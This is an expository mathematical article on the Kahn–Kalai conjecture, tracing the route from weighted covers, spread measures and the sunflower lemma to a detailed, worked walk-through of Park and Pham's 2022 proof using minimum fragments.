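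To prove it, one has to produce the list, and Kahn and Kalai called this the most obvious difficulty. They offered one idea, which they described as speculative. Let m(p) be the probability that a p-random subset belongs to F, and let m′(p) be its rate of increase. They proved that

p m′(p) ≥ m(p) log_p m(p),

where log_p is the logarithm to base p. The two sides are equal if F consists of all sets that contain one fixed set A. In that case m(p) = p^|A|, both sides are |A| p^|A|, and A alone is a cover whose cost is exactly m(p). This suggested that whenever the two sides are close, F should have a cheap cover, where "close" means within a factor of order log(1/p). They conjectured as much, and also that for every family the two sides are this close at some density between p_c and a constant times p_c/log |X|. Together the two statements would imply the main conjecture.

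Kahn and Kalai found it odd that they could neither prove nor disprove the second statement, since it depends only on how many members of each size F has, and the Kruskal–Katona theorem describes exactly which sequences of numbers can occur. Park and Pham's later proof constructs the cover directly, without using either statement.

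## From sunflowers to the fractional version, 2010–2021

The first general theorem of this kind was a weaker version of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, in which a cover may count a set in part. Michel Talagrand conjectured it in 2010, and Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park proved it in 2019. They used a method that four other researchers had just invented for an old problem about sunflowers, which are a type of family of sets.

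### Covers with weights

A weighted cover of an increasing family F assigns a weight g(S) ≥ 0 to every subset S of X. For each member T of F, the weights of the subsets of T must add up to at least 1. The cost of the cover at p is

Σ g(S) p^|S|, summed over all subsets S of X.

The fractional expectation threshold q_f is the largest p at which F has a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2.

An ordinary cover is a weighted cover whose weights are all 0 or 1, so q ≤ q_f. The two-line proof that q ≤ p_c also shows that q_f ≤ p_c if we replace the number of sets that a p-random subset contains with their total weight.

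In majority voting among five people, weighted covers give a better lower bound on p_c than ordinary covers do. Let X have five elements and let F consist of the subsets with at least three elements. By symmetry, p_c = 1/2. The ten triples form a cover whose sum Σp^|S| is 10p³, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.368. The best ordinary cover consists of two disjoint pairs and the four triples that contain neither pair. Its sum is 2p² + 4p³, which reaches 1/2 at q ≈ 0.377. If each of the ten pairs instead gets weight 1/3, the weights inside every triple add up to 1, because a triple contains three pairs. The weighted sum is 10p²/3, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.387. No weighted cover does better, so q_f ≈ 0.387.

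The best weighted cover in this example treats all five elements alike. A best weighted cover can always be chosen to be symmetric, because averaging a weighted cover over all the symmetries of F gives another weighted cover with the same cost. Kahn and Kalai asked how much one loses by insisting on a symmetric cover, and for weighted covers this argument shows that one loses nothing.

### If no weighted cover is cheap

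The main advantage of weights is that they turn the search for an optimal cover into a linear programme, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Every linear programme of this kind has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value.

The cover is like a purchase. One unit of the set S costs p^|S| and provides one unit of service to every member of F that contains S, and each member needs one unit of service in total. A competitor offers to serve each member T directly for a fee h(T). If the fees of all the members that contain some S add up to more than p^|S|, the buyer is better off with S, so the competitor has to keep every such sum at or below p^|S|. Under this restriction, the total fees can't exceed the cost of the cheapest weighted cover, and the duality theorem states that the highest possible total equals that cost.

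Suppose, then, that every weighted cover costs more than 1/2 at p. Some choice of fees brings in more than 1/2. Dividing each fee by the total gives a probability distribution on F, and a random member T drawn from it satisfies

P(T contains S) ≤ 2p^|S| ≤ (2p)^|S|

for every non-empty S. A distribution is called a-spread if the random set contains any fixed set A with probability at most a^|A|. So if F has no cheap weighted cover at p, it carries a (2p)-spread measure. One may also assume that this measure lives on the minimal elements of F, because replacing T by a minimal element inside it can only lower the probability of containing S.

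In the voting example the distribution is a uniformly random triple. It contains a given pair with probability 3/10, which is exactly the allowed 2q_f². It contains a given element with probability 0.6, below the allowed 2q_f ≈ 0.77, and equals a given triple with probability 0.1, below the allowed 2q_f³ ≈ 0.116. The bound is therefore tight for the pairs, and the best cover gives its weight to these same sets.

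The converse doesn't need a duality theorem. If F carries an a-spread measure, the argument used for ordinary covers in the block example also applies to weighted covers. For any weighted cover, the expected total weight of its sets contained in a random set of density a is at least 1, so q_f < a. For the blocks, this gives q_f < 0.01.

Kelly (2026), in *Thresholds for designs via spreadness and refined absorption*, suggests looking at the two extremes of the definition. For single elements, a-spread means that no element appears with probability above a. For whole sets of size ℓ, it requires at least a^(−ℓ) sets. For intermediate sizes, the condition prevents the elements from being too strongly correlated.

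### Perfect matchings as a test

Take the complete graph on n vertices, with n even, and choose one of its perfect matchings uniformly at random. Fix s disjoint edges. The matching contains the first of them with probability 1/(n−1), because an endpoint is equally likely to be paired with any other vertex. Given that, it contains the second with probability 1/(n−3), and so on. The probability that it contains all s edges is

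1 / ((n−1)(n−3)···(n−2s+1)).

Each new factor in the denominator is smaller than the one before, so the geometric mean of the factors is lowest when s = n/2. The denominator is then the number of perfect matchings, about √2 (n/e)^(n/2). The geometric mean is therefore never below n/e, so the probability is at most (e/n)^s. If two of the fixed edges share a vertex, the probability is 0. The uniform distribution is thus (e/n)-spread. Kelly gives a similar proof for bipartite graphs with n vertices on each side, where the probability is (n−s)!/n!.

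It follows that q_f < e/n. Counting all the perfect matchings already gave a lower bound on q of about e × 8^(−1/n)/n, so with a thousand vertices both nq and nq_f lie between 2.712 and 2.719. The threshold is at average degree 7.3, but a cover that treats vertices differently or uses weights cannot raise the estimate above this range.

An a-spread measure on F gives an upper bound on q_f. To bound the threshold from above, one must also show that a random set of density not much above a is likely to contain a member of F. The first result this strong came from work on sunflowers.

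### Sunflowers

A sunflower with r petals is a collection of r distinct sets in which every two have the same intersection, called the core. The core may be empty, so r disjoint sets form a sunflower. Erdős and Rado proved in 1960 that every family of more than ℓ!(r−1)^ℓ sets of size at most ℓ contains a sunflower with r petals.

Rao (2025) gives their argument in *The Story of Sunflowers*. They pick disjoint sets from the family one after another for as long as possible. If this produces r sets, they form a sunflower. If it stops earlier, the chosen sets together contain at most (r−1)ℓ elements, and every set in the family contains at least one of these elements. Some element therefore lies in at least a fraction 1/((r−1)ℓ) of the sets. They keep only the sets that contain it, delete it from them, and repeat the argument with sets of size ℓ−1. The deleted elements become part of the core.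 The factors lost over all the steps multiply to ℓ!(r−1)^ℓ.

Erdős and Rado conjectured that C^ℓ sets of size ℓ are enough to guarantee a sunflower of r sets, where C depends only on r. A block construction shows that C must be at least r−1. It uses ℓ disjoint blocks of r−1 elements each and consists of all (r−1)^ℓ sets with one element in each block. Among any r of these sets, two must share an element in the first block. If the r sets formed a sunflower, they would all contain that element. The same argument applies to every block, so the r sets could not be distinct.

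Progress was slow for nearly sixty years. The best bound for r = 3, which Kostochka proved in 1997, improved on ℓ! only by a factor of about (log log log ℓ / log log ℓ)^ℓ. Then *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma* (Alweiss, Lovett and colleagues, 2019) replaced the factorial with a power of a logarithm, showing that (C r³ log ℓ log log ℓ)^ℓ sets suffice. Others soon improved this to (C r log ℓ)^ℓ. *Paper Reading* (Jin, 2023), a set of notes on an earlier survey by Rao, contains a proof with C = 128 and logarithms to base 2. For three petals, this improves on the 1960 bound once the sets have more than about 6,600 elements. For sets of a million elements, the ℓ-th root of the bound falls from about 736,000 to about 7,700.

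The Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture is still open. *Bounded VC-dimension implies the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture*, a paper of September 2026, proves it for families of bounded VC-dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a family of sets is. In *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture*, Bucić, He and Lee (2026) proved a related conjecture, which bounds the size of a family in terms of the size of the ground set instead of the size of the members. They showed that a family of subsets of an n-element set without an r-petal sunflower has at most 3(2 − 1/(16r³))^n members. Their proof uses polynomials instead of spread measures, and ChatGPT 6 Astra Pro found its central step.

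### The threshold problem inside the sunflower problem

Alweiss and colleagues split the proof into two cases, as Erdős and Rado had in 1960, but looked for a popular set instead of a popular element. Let H be a family of at least κ^ℓ sets of size ℓ. Suppose some non-empty set A lies in more than a fraction κ^(−|A|) of them. Keeping only those sets and deleting A from each leaves more than κ^(ℓ−|A|) sets of size ℓ−|A|. The same argument then applies to these smaller sets, and A becomes part of the core.

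If there is no such A, the uniform distribution on H is (1/κ)-spread. If every element of X is given one of r colours at random, the elements of any one colour form a (1/r)-random subset of X. If such a subset contains a member of H with probability greater than 1 − 1/r, the expected number of colours that contain no member of H is less than 1, so in some colouring every colour contains one. These r members of H are disjoint and so form a sunflower.

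The sunflower problem thus reduces to a threshold question about how spread a family must be before a random set of a given density is likely to contain one of its members. Alweiss and colleagues proved that κ = (log ℓ)^(1+o(1)) is enough, and κ cannot be much smaller. Suppose H consists of all sets with one element in each of ℓ blocks of size κ. A random set of density 1/2 misses a given block with probability 2^(−κ), so it is unlikely to hit all ℓ blocks unless κ is at least about log₂ ℓ. The same obstacle makes the logarithm necessary in the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. The sunflower conjecture may well hold without a logarithm, as Rao points out, but a proof would have to find r disjoint sets differently.

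### What one random set achieves

In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks of 100 elements, let S be a set with one element in each block, and let W be a random set of density 0.02. The goal is for W to contain any member of the family. W contains only about 20 of the 1,000 elements of S, but it hits about 867 of the blocks. Let S′ use an element of W in each of those blocks and agree with S in the other 133. S′ is also a member of the family, it lies inside W ∪ S, and only about 133 of its elements are missing from W.

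A second random set of density 0.02 reduces the number of missing elements to about 18, a third to 2.3 and a fourth to 0.3. Together the four sets have density 0.078, slightly above the true threshold of 0.070. Each round adds a set whose density is twice the spread of 0.01, and divides the number of missing elements by a constant. The number of rounds is therefore proportional to log ℓ.

In an arbitrary spread family there are no blocks, and it is not obvious that a suitable S′ exists. Alweiss and colleagues proved that it usually does by a counting argument, modelled on Razborov's proof of a result about logical formulas, Håstad's switching lemma. Let H be a family of sets of size ℓ whose uniform distribution is a-spread, let n be the size of X, and let W be a random set of exactly pn elements. Call the pair (W, S) good if W ∪ S contains a member S′ of H with at most 0.9ℓ elements outside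 W, and bad otherwise. Every bad pair has a short description, so there cannot be many of them. The description consists of four pieces of information:

1. The union Z = W ∪ S. There are at most p^(−ℓ) times as many possibilities for Z as there are for W.
2. The set A = S ∩ S*, where S* is a member of H inside Z, chosen by a fixed rule that depends only on Z. Given Z, there are at most 2^ℓ possibilities for A.
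3. Which member of H is S. Since S* lies inside W ∪ S, all its elements outside W belong to S and hence to A. The pair is bad, so A has more than 0.9ℓ elements. Because H is a-spread, at most a^(0.9ℓ) |H| members contain A.
4. The part of S that lies in W, for which there are at most 2^ℓ possibilities.

Anyone who has these four pieces can reconstruct both S and W. Multiplying the numbers of possibilities and dividing by the number of all pairs gives

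fraction of bad pairs ≤ (4a^0.9 / p)^ℓ.

At p = 8a^0.9 this is 2^(−ℓ), so nearly every pair is good.

The step can be repeated after discarding the bad members and replacing each good S with the missing part S′ \ W. This part lies inside S because S′ is contained in W ∪ S. Any set A contained in the replacement was therefore already contained in S, so the number of members that contain A does not rise. If several members get the same replacement, it is counted once for each of them. The new family is almost as large as the old one and almost as spread, and its sets are at most 0.9 times as big.

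### The fractional theorem

Two months after the sunflower paper appeared, Frankston and colleagues proved that there is a universal constant K such that, for every finite set X and every non-trivial increasing family F,

p_c ≤ K q_f log ℓ.

The *Annals of Mathematics* published Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park's proof of the fractional version in 2021. They had noticed that duality provides the spread measure needed for the sunflower argument. If a family F has fractional expectation threshold q_f, then its minimal elements carry a measure that is (2q_f)-spread, up to a negligible adjustment. A random set that is likely to contain one of these minimal elements is then likely to belong to F. Kalai wrote in a blog post, *Amazing! Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan, Jinyoung Park*, that he had expected major applications of the sunflower method but that this one surprised him.

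The count above gives too weak a bound for this purpose. In the sunflower problem 1/a is close to log ℓ, so a^0.9 is larger than a by a factor of only about (log ℓ)^0.1. For perfect matchings a = e/n, so each round would need a density of order n^(−0.9), far above the true threshold of order (log n)/n. An exponent closer to 1 lowers this density, but each round then achieves less, so more rounds are needed. The best choice of exponent still leaves an extra factor of order log(1/a), which for perfect matchings gives a bound of order (log n)²/n.

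The count is wasteful in the third piece of information. It allows S to be any member of H that contains A, but S must also lie inside Z, which is already known. Since Z has density about p, a member containing A should have its other ℓ − |A| elements in Z with probability about p^(ℓ−|A|). That would leave about a^|A| p^(ℓ−|A|) |H| candidates for S.

This is only an average, and an unusual Z may contain many more. Frankston and colleagues therefore split the bad pairs into two kinds. With p = Ca for a large constant C, they call a pair pathological if, for some subset A of S with more than 0.9ℓ elements, the number of members that contain A and lie within Z is more than C^(ℓ/2) times the expected bound.

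For the other pairs, the third piece has at most C^(ℓ/2) a^|A| p^(ℓ−|A|) |H| possibilities. The powers of p now nearly cancel against the p^(−ℓ) from the first piece, and the fraction of such bad pairs is at most

4^ℓ C^(ℓ/2) (a/p)^|A| ≤ (4/C^0.4)^ℓ.

Pathological pairs need a different description, which specifies S first and then the rest of Z. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t, so very few choices of Z contain that many more members than expected. The fraction of pathological pairs is at most (16/C^0.5)^ℓ. Both bounds are exponentially small for any a once C is well above 256. A round therefore uses a density of order a, with no loss in the exponent.

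### Where the logarithm comes from

Each round shrinks the sets by a factor of 0.9, so it takes about 10 log ℓ rounds to reduce their size from ℓ to √(log ℓ). Frankston and colleagues stop there because the count is unreliable for very small sets. A bound such as 2^(−ℓ) is of little use when ℓ is 2. They finish by taking one larger random set, of density about a log ℓ, and applying Janson's inequality. This refinement of the second-moment method bounds the probability that a random set contains none of a given list of sets. They discard less than half of the family over all the rounds, so the spread stays within a factor of two of its original value.

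The rounds have a total density of about 10 C a log ℓ. With a of order q_f, this is the bound in the theorem. The proof does not optimize the constant K, which is at least in the thousands. For perfect matchings on a thousand vertices, the resulting bound on p_c is above 1 and therefore trivial. The theorem is useful for estimating the order of magnitude of a threshold as n grows.

Most of the rounds deal with very few elements. After 22 of them, less than a tenth of the original ℓ elements can still be missing, however large ℓ is. The logarithm comes from the rounds needed for the last elements. A second theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Each element of X gets an independent random weight, uniform between 0 and 1, and the weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its elements. If H is a-spread, the lightest member of H has weight at most a constant times aℓ, without a logarithm.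 Elements that arrive in later rounds have larger weights, but their number falls geometrically while the weight rises only in proportion to the number of rounds.

In the block example, the total weight depends on typical elements, but the threshold depends on the heaviest one. The member with the smallest total weight consists of the lightest element from each block. These 1,000 elements have an average weight of 1/101, so they total about 9.9, close to aℓ = 10. The heaviest of them has a median weight of 0.070, which is p_c because taking all elements with weight below p gives a p-random subset.

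For some properties, the last elements require less than a full logarithmic factor. The threshold for triangle factors exceeds the expected-count estimate only by a factor of order (log n)^(1/3), but the proof uses about log ℓ rounds there too. Frankston and colleagues asked whether the logarithm in their argument somehow reflects the coupon-collector effect, and whether one could adapt the method to give the smaller powers directly.

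### Why the 2006 conjecture remained open

Frankston and colleagues noted that all the applications of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture they knew of follow just as easily from the fractional theorem. But the conjecture has q in place of q_f, and since q may be smaller, the theorem does not imply the conjecture. It would if q_f were always at most a constant times q, which Talagrand had also conjectured. Until 2022, most people expected a proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture to come that way.

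The proof of the fractional theorem cannot simply be repeated with q, because it begins with a spread measure, which is guaranteed to exist only when covers may have fractional weights. When the weights must be 0 or 1, minimising the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in a cover is no longer a linear programme, and the maximum of the fractional problem's dual may be less than this minimum.

This already happens in the voting example. At p = 0.38, the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in any ordinary cover is more than 1/2. If duality held for ordinary covers, there would be a distribution on F under which each pair has probability at most 2p² ≈ 0.289. But every member of F contains at least three of the ten pairs, so under any distribution some pair has probability at least 0.3, and the required distribution does not exist.

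With five elements the discrepancy is tiny, and a constant factor would absorb it, but nobody could show that a constant factor is enough for families in general. So nobody could derive a suitable measure on F just from knowing that F had no ordinary cover of low total weight at p. Without such a measure, they could not bound the number of members that contain A, which is the third step of the count.

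## The Park–Pham proof of March 2022, step by step

Any random set may leave some members of the family far from complete. The earlier proofs needed the measure to show that there are few such members. Park and Pham got past this obstacle by showing instead that a collection of sets with small total weight covers all such members, however many there are.

### How the proof came about

According to White (2022), in *Math Magic*, Park, then an assistant professor at Stanford, and Pham, a doctoral student there, had been working for months on a different problem when they got the idea. The problem was a conjecture of Talagrand's about selector processes. In a selector process, one starts with a list of ways to assign non-negative weights to the elements of X, draws a p-random subset, and records the largest total weight that any weighting on the list gives it. Talagrand conjectured that the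 event that this maximum exceeds a certain constant times its average always has a cover of cost at most 1/2. As in the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, an unlikely event must have a low-cost cover. The method settled both conjectures, and *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture* (2024) proves a single statement that strengthens both.

According to an article in *Quanta*, Park and Pham had not meant to attack the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, and they made the proof work during one sleepless night in March. They posted the six-page proof on 31 March 2022. Avi Wigderson, in whose group Park had been a postdoc the year before, gives a slightly different account in IAS's *Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham Prove the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*. He recalls Park working relentlessly on this conjecture and related ones.

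Kalai announced the result on a blog two days after it appeared, and a week later Filmus had written an exposition. Kahn told *Quanta* that things people had thought hopeless had turned out to be "not even hard". The *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* received the paper in May 2022 and published it over nine pages in 2024. Park and Pham shared the Dénes König Prize for it the same year, according to the encyclopedia article *Jinyoung Park (mathematician)*.

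### The statement for random sets of a fixed size

Let N be the number of elements of X, and let H be a family of subsets of X with at most ℓ elements each, where ℓ ≥ 2. H need not be increasing, and covers and costs mean the same as before. Park and Pham proved that there is a universal constant L for which the following holds:

Suppose H has no cover G with ∑_{S∈G} p^{|S|} ≤ 1/2. Then a uniformly random set of L p log ℓ · N elements of X contains a member of H with probability tending to 1 as ℓ → ∞.

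To deduce the conjecture from the theorem, let F be a non-trivial increasing family and let H consist of its minimal elements. Every member of F contains a minimal element, so a collection of sets covers F exactly when it covers H. Take any p above q. Since q is the largest density at which F has a cover G with Σ_{S∈G} q^|S| ≤ 1/2, H has no such cover at p. By the theorem, a random set of L p log ℓ · N elements is likely to contain a minimal element of F, and therefore to belong to F.

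This is nearly the bound p_c ≤ K q log ℓ, but there are three loose ends.

- The conjecture has to hold for every ℓ, not just in the limit. The proof takes care of this, because it gives a probability above 98% for every ℓ ≥ 2.
- If L p log ℓ is greater than 1, no set is large enough for the theorem. In that case the bound holds anyway, since p_c is never above 1.
- The threshold p_c refers to random subsets that include each element independently, and the size of such a subset varies.

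For the last of these, *The Park–Pham Theorem with Optimal Convergence Rate* (Bell, 2022) adds elements to X that lie in no member of H. These don't change p_c, q or ℓ, but once X is large enough, the size of a random subset hardly varies relative to its mean. If m is the required number of elements, a random subset of density 1.01 m/N then has at least m elements with probability close to 1, and any surplus elements don't matter because F is increasing. So p_c is at most 1.01 L p log ℓ. The 1% can be made arbitrarily small and p arbitrarily close to q, which gives p_c ≤ L q log ℓ.

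The extra elements also make rounding harmless, so quantities such as L p N can pass for whole numbers from now on.

### Minimum fragments

Suppose that a random set W is given, and consider a member S of H. The obvious measure of how far W is from containing S is the number of elements in S \ W, the part of S outside W. In the example of the 1,000 blocks, however, it paid to replace S by another member S′ inside W ∪ S that makes better use of W. Park and Pham use the best replacement there is. Among all members of H that lie inside W ∪ S, choose an S′ with the fewest elements outside W, settling ties by any fixed rule. The set

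T = S′ \ W

is the minimum fragment of S with respect to W.

Take H = {123, 145, 456}, where 123 is short for the set {1,2,3}. The minimum fragments for two choices of W are:

| W | S | Members of H inside W ∪ S | Minimum fragment T |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4,5} | 123 | 123, 145 | {1} |
| {4,5} | 145 | 145 | {1} |
| {4,5} | 456 | 456 | {6} |
| {2} | 123 | 123 | {1,3} |
| {2} | 145 | 145 | {1,4,5} |
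| {2} | 456 | 456 | {4,5,6} |

In the first row, W contains no element of 123, but the fragment is only {1}, because 145 lies inside {1,2,3,4,5} and W contains every element of 145 except 1. The second row has the same fragment, so the single set {1} stands for two members of H.

The proof depends on two properties of T. The first is that T is always a subset of S, because S′ lies inside W ∪ S and T is the part of S′ outside W. So the one-set collection {T} covers S.

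For the second property, let Z = W ∪ T. This set contains at least one member of H, namely S′. Now remove any element x of T from Z. If some member of H still fitted inside, it would also lie inside W ∪ S, and its part outside W would be contained in T without x. It would thus have fewer elements outside W than S′ has, which contradicts the choice of S′. So no member of H fits inside Z without x, which means that every member inside Z contains x. Since x was an arbitrary element of T,

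every member of H that lies inside W ∪ T contains the whole of T.

Filmus presents the step with this element-by-element argument. It requires only that no other fragment is a proper subset of T, not that T has the smallest possible size. Park and Vondrák (2023), in *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, use fragments that are minimal in this weaker sense, so there are no ties to break.

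### Large fragments and small ones

Suppose each member of H has at most k elements, where k need not be a whole number (later it will be a number such as 0.9ℓ). A fragment is large if it has at least 0.9k elements, and small otherwise.

All the large fragments go into a collection U(W), which will be part of a cover. The small fragments form a new family H′, in which each set appears only once, even if it is the fragment of many members of H. If the fragment of a set S in H is large, then U(W) covers S. If it is small, then H′ contains a subset of S with fewer than 0.9k elements, and any set that later covers this subset will also cover S.

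In the small example k = 3, so a fragment is large if it has at least 2.7 elements, meaning three. For W = {4,5}, all fragments are small, U(W) is empty, and H′ consists of {1} and {6}. For W = {2}, U(W) consists of {1,4,5} and {4,5,6}, and H′ contains only {1,3}.

H always has a cover, such as H itself or the collection of all minimum fragments. The proof depends on the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in the cover, and the large fragments contribute very little to this sum.

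### The key lemma

Let H be any family of subsets of a set Y with M elements, and let no member of H have more than k elements. Let W be a uniformly random subset of Y with w elements, where w ≥ λpM for some λ ≥ 1. Then the average cost of U(W) at p, taken over all choices of W, is at most

2^k · λ^(−0.9k).

Let C(a,b) be the number of b-element subsets of an a-element set. The average cost is the sum of p^|T| over all pairs (W,T) in which T is a large minimum fragment with respect to W, divided by C(M,w), the number of possible sets W. So we have to count the pairs in which T has m elements, for each m ≥ 0.9k.

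Park and Pham choose the union Z = W ∪ T first, which Park and Vondrák call the key double-counting trick of the proof. The natural order, choosing W first and then counting its fragments, fails because a single W can have an enormous number of large fragments.

**Choosing Z.** Since T lies outside W, the union has exactly w + m elements, so there are at most C(M, w+m) possibilities. This number equals

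C(M,w) · (M−w)/(w+1) · (M−w−1)/(w+2) ··· (M−w−m+1)/(w+m).

Each of the m fractions is below M/w, which is at most 1/(λp), so the number of possible unions is at most C(M,w) · (λp)^(−m).

**Choosing T inside Z.** Z contains at least one member of H. Park and Pham choose one, S_Z, by a rule that depends only on Z and not on how Z splits into W and T. By the second property of fragments, T lies inside S_Z. S_Z has at most k elements, so it has at most C(k,m) subsets of size m (with k rounded down if necessary), and T is one of them. Once Z and T are known, W is Z \ T.

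The number of pairs with |T| = m is therefore at most C(M,w) · (λp)^(−m) · C(k,m). Each pair contributes p^m to the cost, and this cancels the p^(−m). After division by C(M,w), the fragments of size m contribute at most

λ^(−m) · C(k,m)

to the average cost. In the sum over all m from 0.9k to k, every λ^(−m) is at most λ^(−0.9k), and the numbers C(k,m) add up to at most 2^k. This proves the lemma.

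The bound does not depend on p, the size of Y, or the number of members of H. For λ = 1024 = 2^10, it equals 2^k · 2^(−9k) = 2^(−8k). If k is 100, the large fragments contribute at most 2^(−800) on average, even if H has 10^1000 members.

We can check the count by hand in the small example. Let Y = {1,…,6}, let W have two elements, and consider fragments T of size three. Such a fragment must be a member of H disjoint from W. Each of the three members of H is disjoint from three possible sets W, so there are nine candidate pairs. The lemma gives an upper bound of six, one for each five-element set Z, and the true number is three. The sets {1,2,3,4,5}, {1,2,4,5,6} and {1,3,4,5,6} each contain two members of H, and no three-element T lies inside both, so these sets give no pairs. The other three sets Z each contain one member of H and give one pair.

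The change from W to Z also works if W includes each element independently with probability λp. Filmus does it this way. A set Z with m more elements than W has a different probability from W, and the ratio of the two is

P(W)/P(Z) = ((1 − λp)/(λp))^m,

which is again at most (λp)^(−m). With this version there is no need to enlarge X.

### Why the small fragments have to wait

The bound λ^(−m) · C(k,m) is too weak for small fragments, so the proof cannot take the simpler route of putting all the fragments into the cover at once. For k = 1,000,000 and λ = 1024, the fragments with 900,000 or more elements contribute at most 2^(−8,000,000) on average. For fragments with a single element, the bound is 1,000,000/1024, or about 977, far above the target of 1/2. A larger λ would lower the bound, but λ would have to exceed k, which would make W far too dense. In a September 2022 talk on the Park–Pham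 paper, Park described small fragments as "not affordable".

A one-element fragment is hard to cover early on because it could be any of the million elements of S_Z. Later, when the members of the family have only a few elements themselves, there are only a few possibilities, so small fragments can be covered too.

### Repeating the step

Park and Pham start with H₀ = H and draw a random set W₁ of w = 1024pN elements from X. They put the large fragments into a collection U₁, and the small ones form the family H₁. They then draw a random set W₂ of w more elements from X \ W₁, do the same with H₁, and so on.

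At the start of round i the sets have at most k = 0.9^(i−1) ℓ elements, and a fragment counts as large if it has at least 0.9^i ℓ elements. The process stops after r rounds, where r is the smallest whole number with 0.9^r ℓ ≤ 1. This is 9.5 log ℓ rounded up, or 66 rounds for ℓ = 1,000. In the last round every non-empty fragment is large, so H_r is either empty or contains only the empty set.

Let W be the union of all the W_i, and U the union of all the U_i. Since each W_i is a random choice from what is left of X, W is a uniformly random subset of X with r · 1024pN elements. For ℓ ≥ 2, that number is less than 11,300 p log ℓ · N.

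The lemma applies in every round. H_(i−1) depends on the earlier random sets, but once these are fixed it is a family of sets with at most k elements, where k is the size bound at the start of round i, and the lemma holds for every such family. The remaining ground set has at most N elements, so w is large enough for λ = 1024. The average cost of U_i is therefore at most 2^(−8k).

At the start of the last round k is greater than 1, one round earlier it is greater than 10/9, two rounds earlier greater than (10/9)², and so on. The average cost of U is therefore less than

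2^(−8) + 2^(−8·(10/9)) + 2^(−8·(10/9)²) + ··· ≈ 0.0039 + 0.0021 + 0.0011 + ··· < 0.008.

The sum stays below this value however large ℓ is, because the rounds with large sets add almost nothing to it. Nearly all of it comes from the last few rounds.

### Either W contains a member of H or U covers H

When the process ends, either the random set W contains a member of H or the collection U covers H, or both.

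To see this, we can follow a member S of H through the rounds. The first round replaces S with its fragment, the second replaces that fragment with a fragment of its own, and so on. Each set is a subset of the one before, so all of them are subsets of S. If one of the fragments is large, it belongs to U, so U covers S.

If none of them is large, the sequence continues to the end, and H_r contains the empty set. Every set in H_r is S′ \ W_r for some S′ in H_(r−1), this S′ is in turn S″ \ W_(r−1) for some S″ in H_(r−2), and so on back to the original family H. Hence every set in H_r has the form R \ W for some R in H. Since the empty set is one of these sets, some R in H lies inside W.

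So if W contains no member of H, no sequence survives to the end, and U covers every S in H. The member R that W contains need not be the S whose sequence led to the empty set, because each fragment may come from a different member.

Both outcomes can occur in the small example. Suppose that X has some additional elements, and that the first round draws 2 but none of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. As before, {1,4,5} and {4,5,6} go into the cover, and H₁ contains only {1,3}. Suppose that the second round draws 1 but not 3, which leaves {3}. With ℓ = 3 there are eleven rounds. If one of the remaining nine draws 3, then W contains {1,2,3}. If none does, {3} counts as large in the eleventh round and joins the cover. The sets {1,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {3} then cover H.

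### The last step

The argument now uses the assumption about H for the first time. By this assumption, the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in any cover of H is more than 1/2. Whenever W contains no member of H, U is a cover of H, so the sum for U is more than 1/2. But the average of the sum for U is less than 0.008, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/2 with probability less than 0.016. So W contains a member of H with probability greater than 98.4%.

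Together with the reduction to sets of a fixed size, this proves the Kahn–Kalai conjecture with K = 11,300. (Later versions of the argument bring K down to about 6 for large ℓ, and Tran and Vu (2023), in *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, fit the main step on one page.)

Park and Pham state the theorem with a probability that tends to 1 as ℓ grows, so 98.4% is not enough. Almost all of the bound on the probability of failure comes from the last rounds, so it's enough to strengthen those. In roughly the last 3√(log ℓ) rounds, Park and Pham draw sets √(log ℓ) times as large. Every set in U has at least one element, so raising λ by this factor divides each term λ^(−m) by at least √(log ℓ). The bound on the probability of failure falls by at least the same factor, apart from a tiny contribution from the earlier rounds. The larger sets add about 3√(log ℓ) · √(log ℓ) · 1024pN elements, which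 is again of order p log ℓ · N. For ℓ = 1,000,000 there are 132 rounds, the last 11 of them use sets 3.7 times as large, and the bound drops from 1.6% to about 0.4%.

In the block example, let H consist of the sets with one element in each of the 1,000 blocks, and let p = 0.01, which is just above q. The minimum fragment of S is the part of S in the blocks that the random set misses. If there are b such blocks, every fragment has b elements, so the fragments are either all small or all large. If they are large, there are 100^b of them, and their total cost is 100^b · 0.01^b = 1. The next family is then empty, so later rounds add nothing to U. The cost of U is thus 1 in every run that fails, whatever the density of the random sets. It can also be 1 in a run that succeeds, because later random sets may still hit the blocks that were missing when the fragments went into U. The average cost in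 this example is therefore the probability that the fragments are large in some round, which is at least the probability of failure.

### Running the argument backwards

The proof also produces a cover of H whose cost at p is at most 1/2 if it starts from the opposite assumption, that a random set of r · 1024pN elements contains a member of H with probability at most 1/2. Then at least half of all runs end with a collection U that covers H, and U has cost above 1/2 in fewer than 1.6% of runs. So at least 48% of runs produce a cover with cost at most 1/2. Running the process a few times is enough to find one, although finding the minimum fragments of a large family may take very long.

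The cover U depends on which random sets were drawn in the run. For example, if H consists of the perfect matchings of a complete graph, then H is symmetric in the vertices, but U is not, because it depends on where the random edges fell. Park notes that the proof makes crucial use of such asymmetric covers, which the definition of q allows but the definition of p_E does not.

### What the proof does without

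In the sunflower argument, the description of a bad pair (W,S) had to specify S, and the bound on the number of possibilities relied on spread. Park and Pham do not need to recover S, because their cover contains only T, and the same T can serve any number of members. To specify T, it is enough to choose one of the 2^k subsets of S_Z. The proof therefore does not need spread, duality or weighted covers.

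Frankston and colleagues also had to treat pathological pairs separately, because an unusual Z might contain far more members of H than average. The new count handles such a Z without separate treatment, because T must lie inside every member of H that Z contains, so additional members can only reduce the number of possible fragments. They did so for three of the six sets Z in the small example.

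The rounds are also easier to combine. The earlier proof had to preserve the size and spread of the family from round to round and needed Janson's inequality at the end. The new lemma holds for every family, so neither property has to be preserved, and it works down to sets with one element. The logarithm still comes from the number of rounds.

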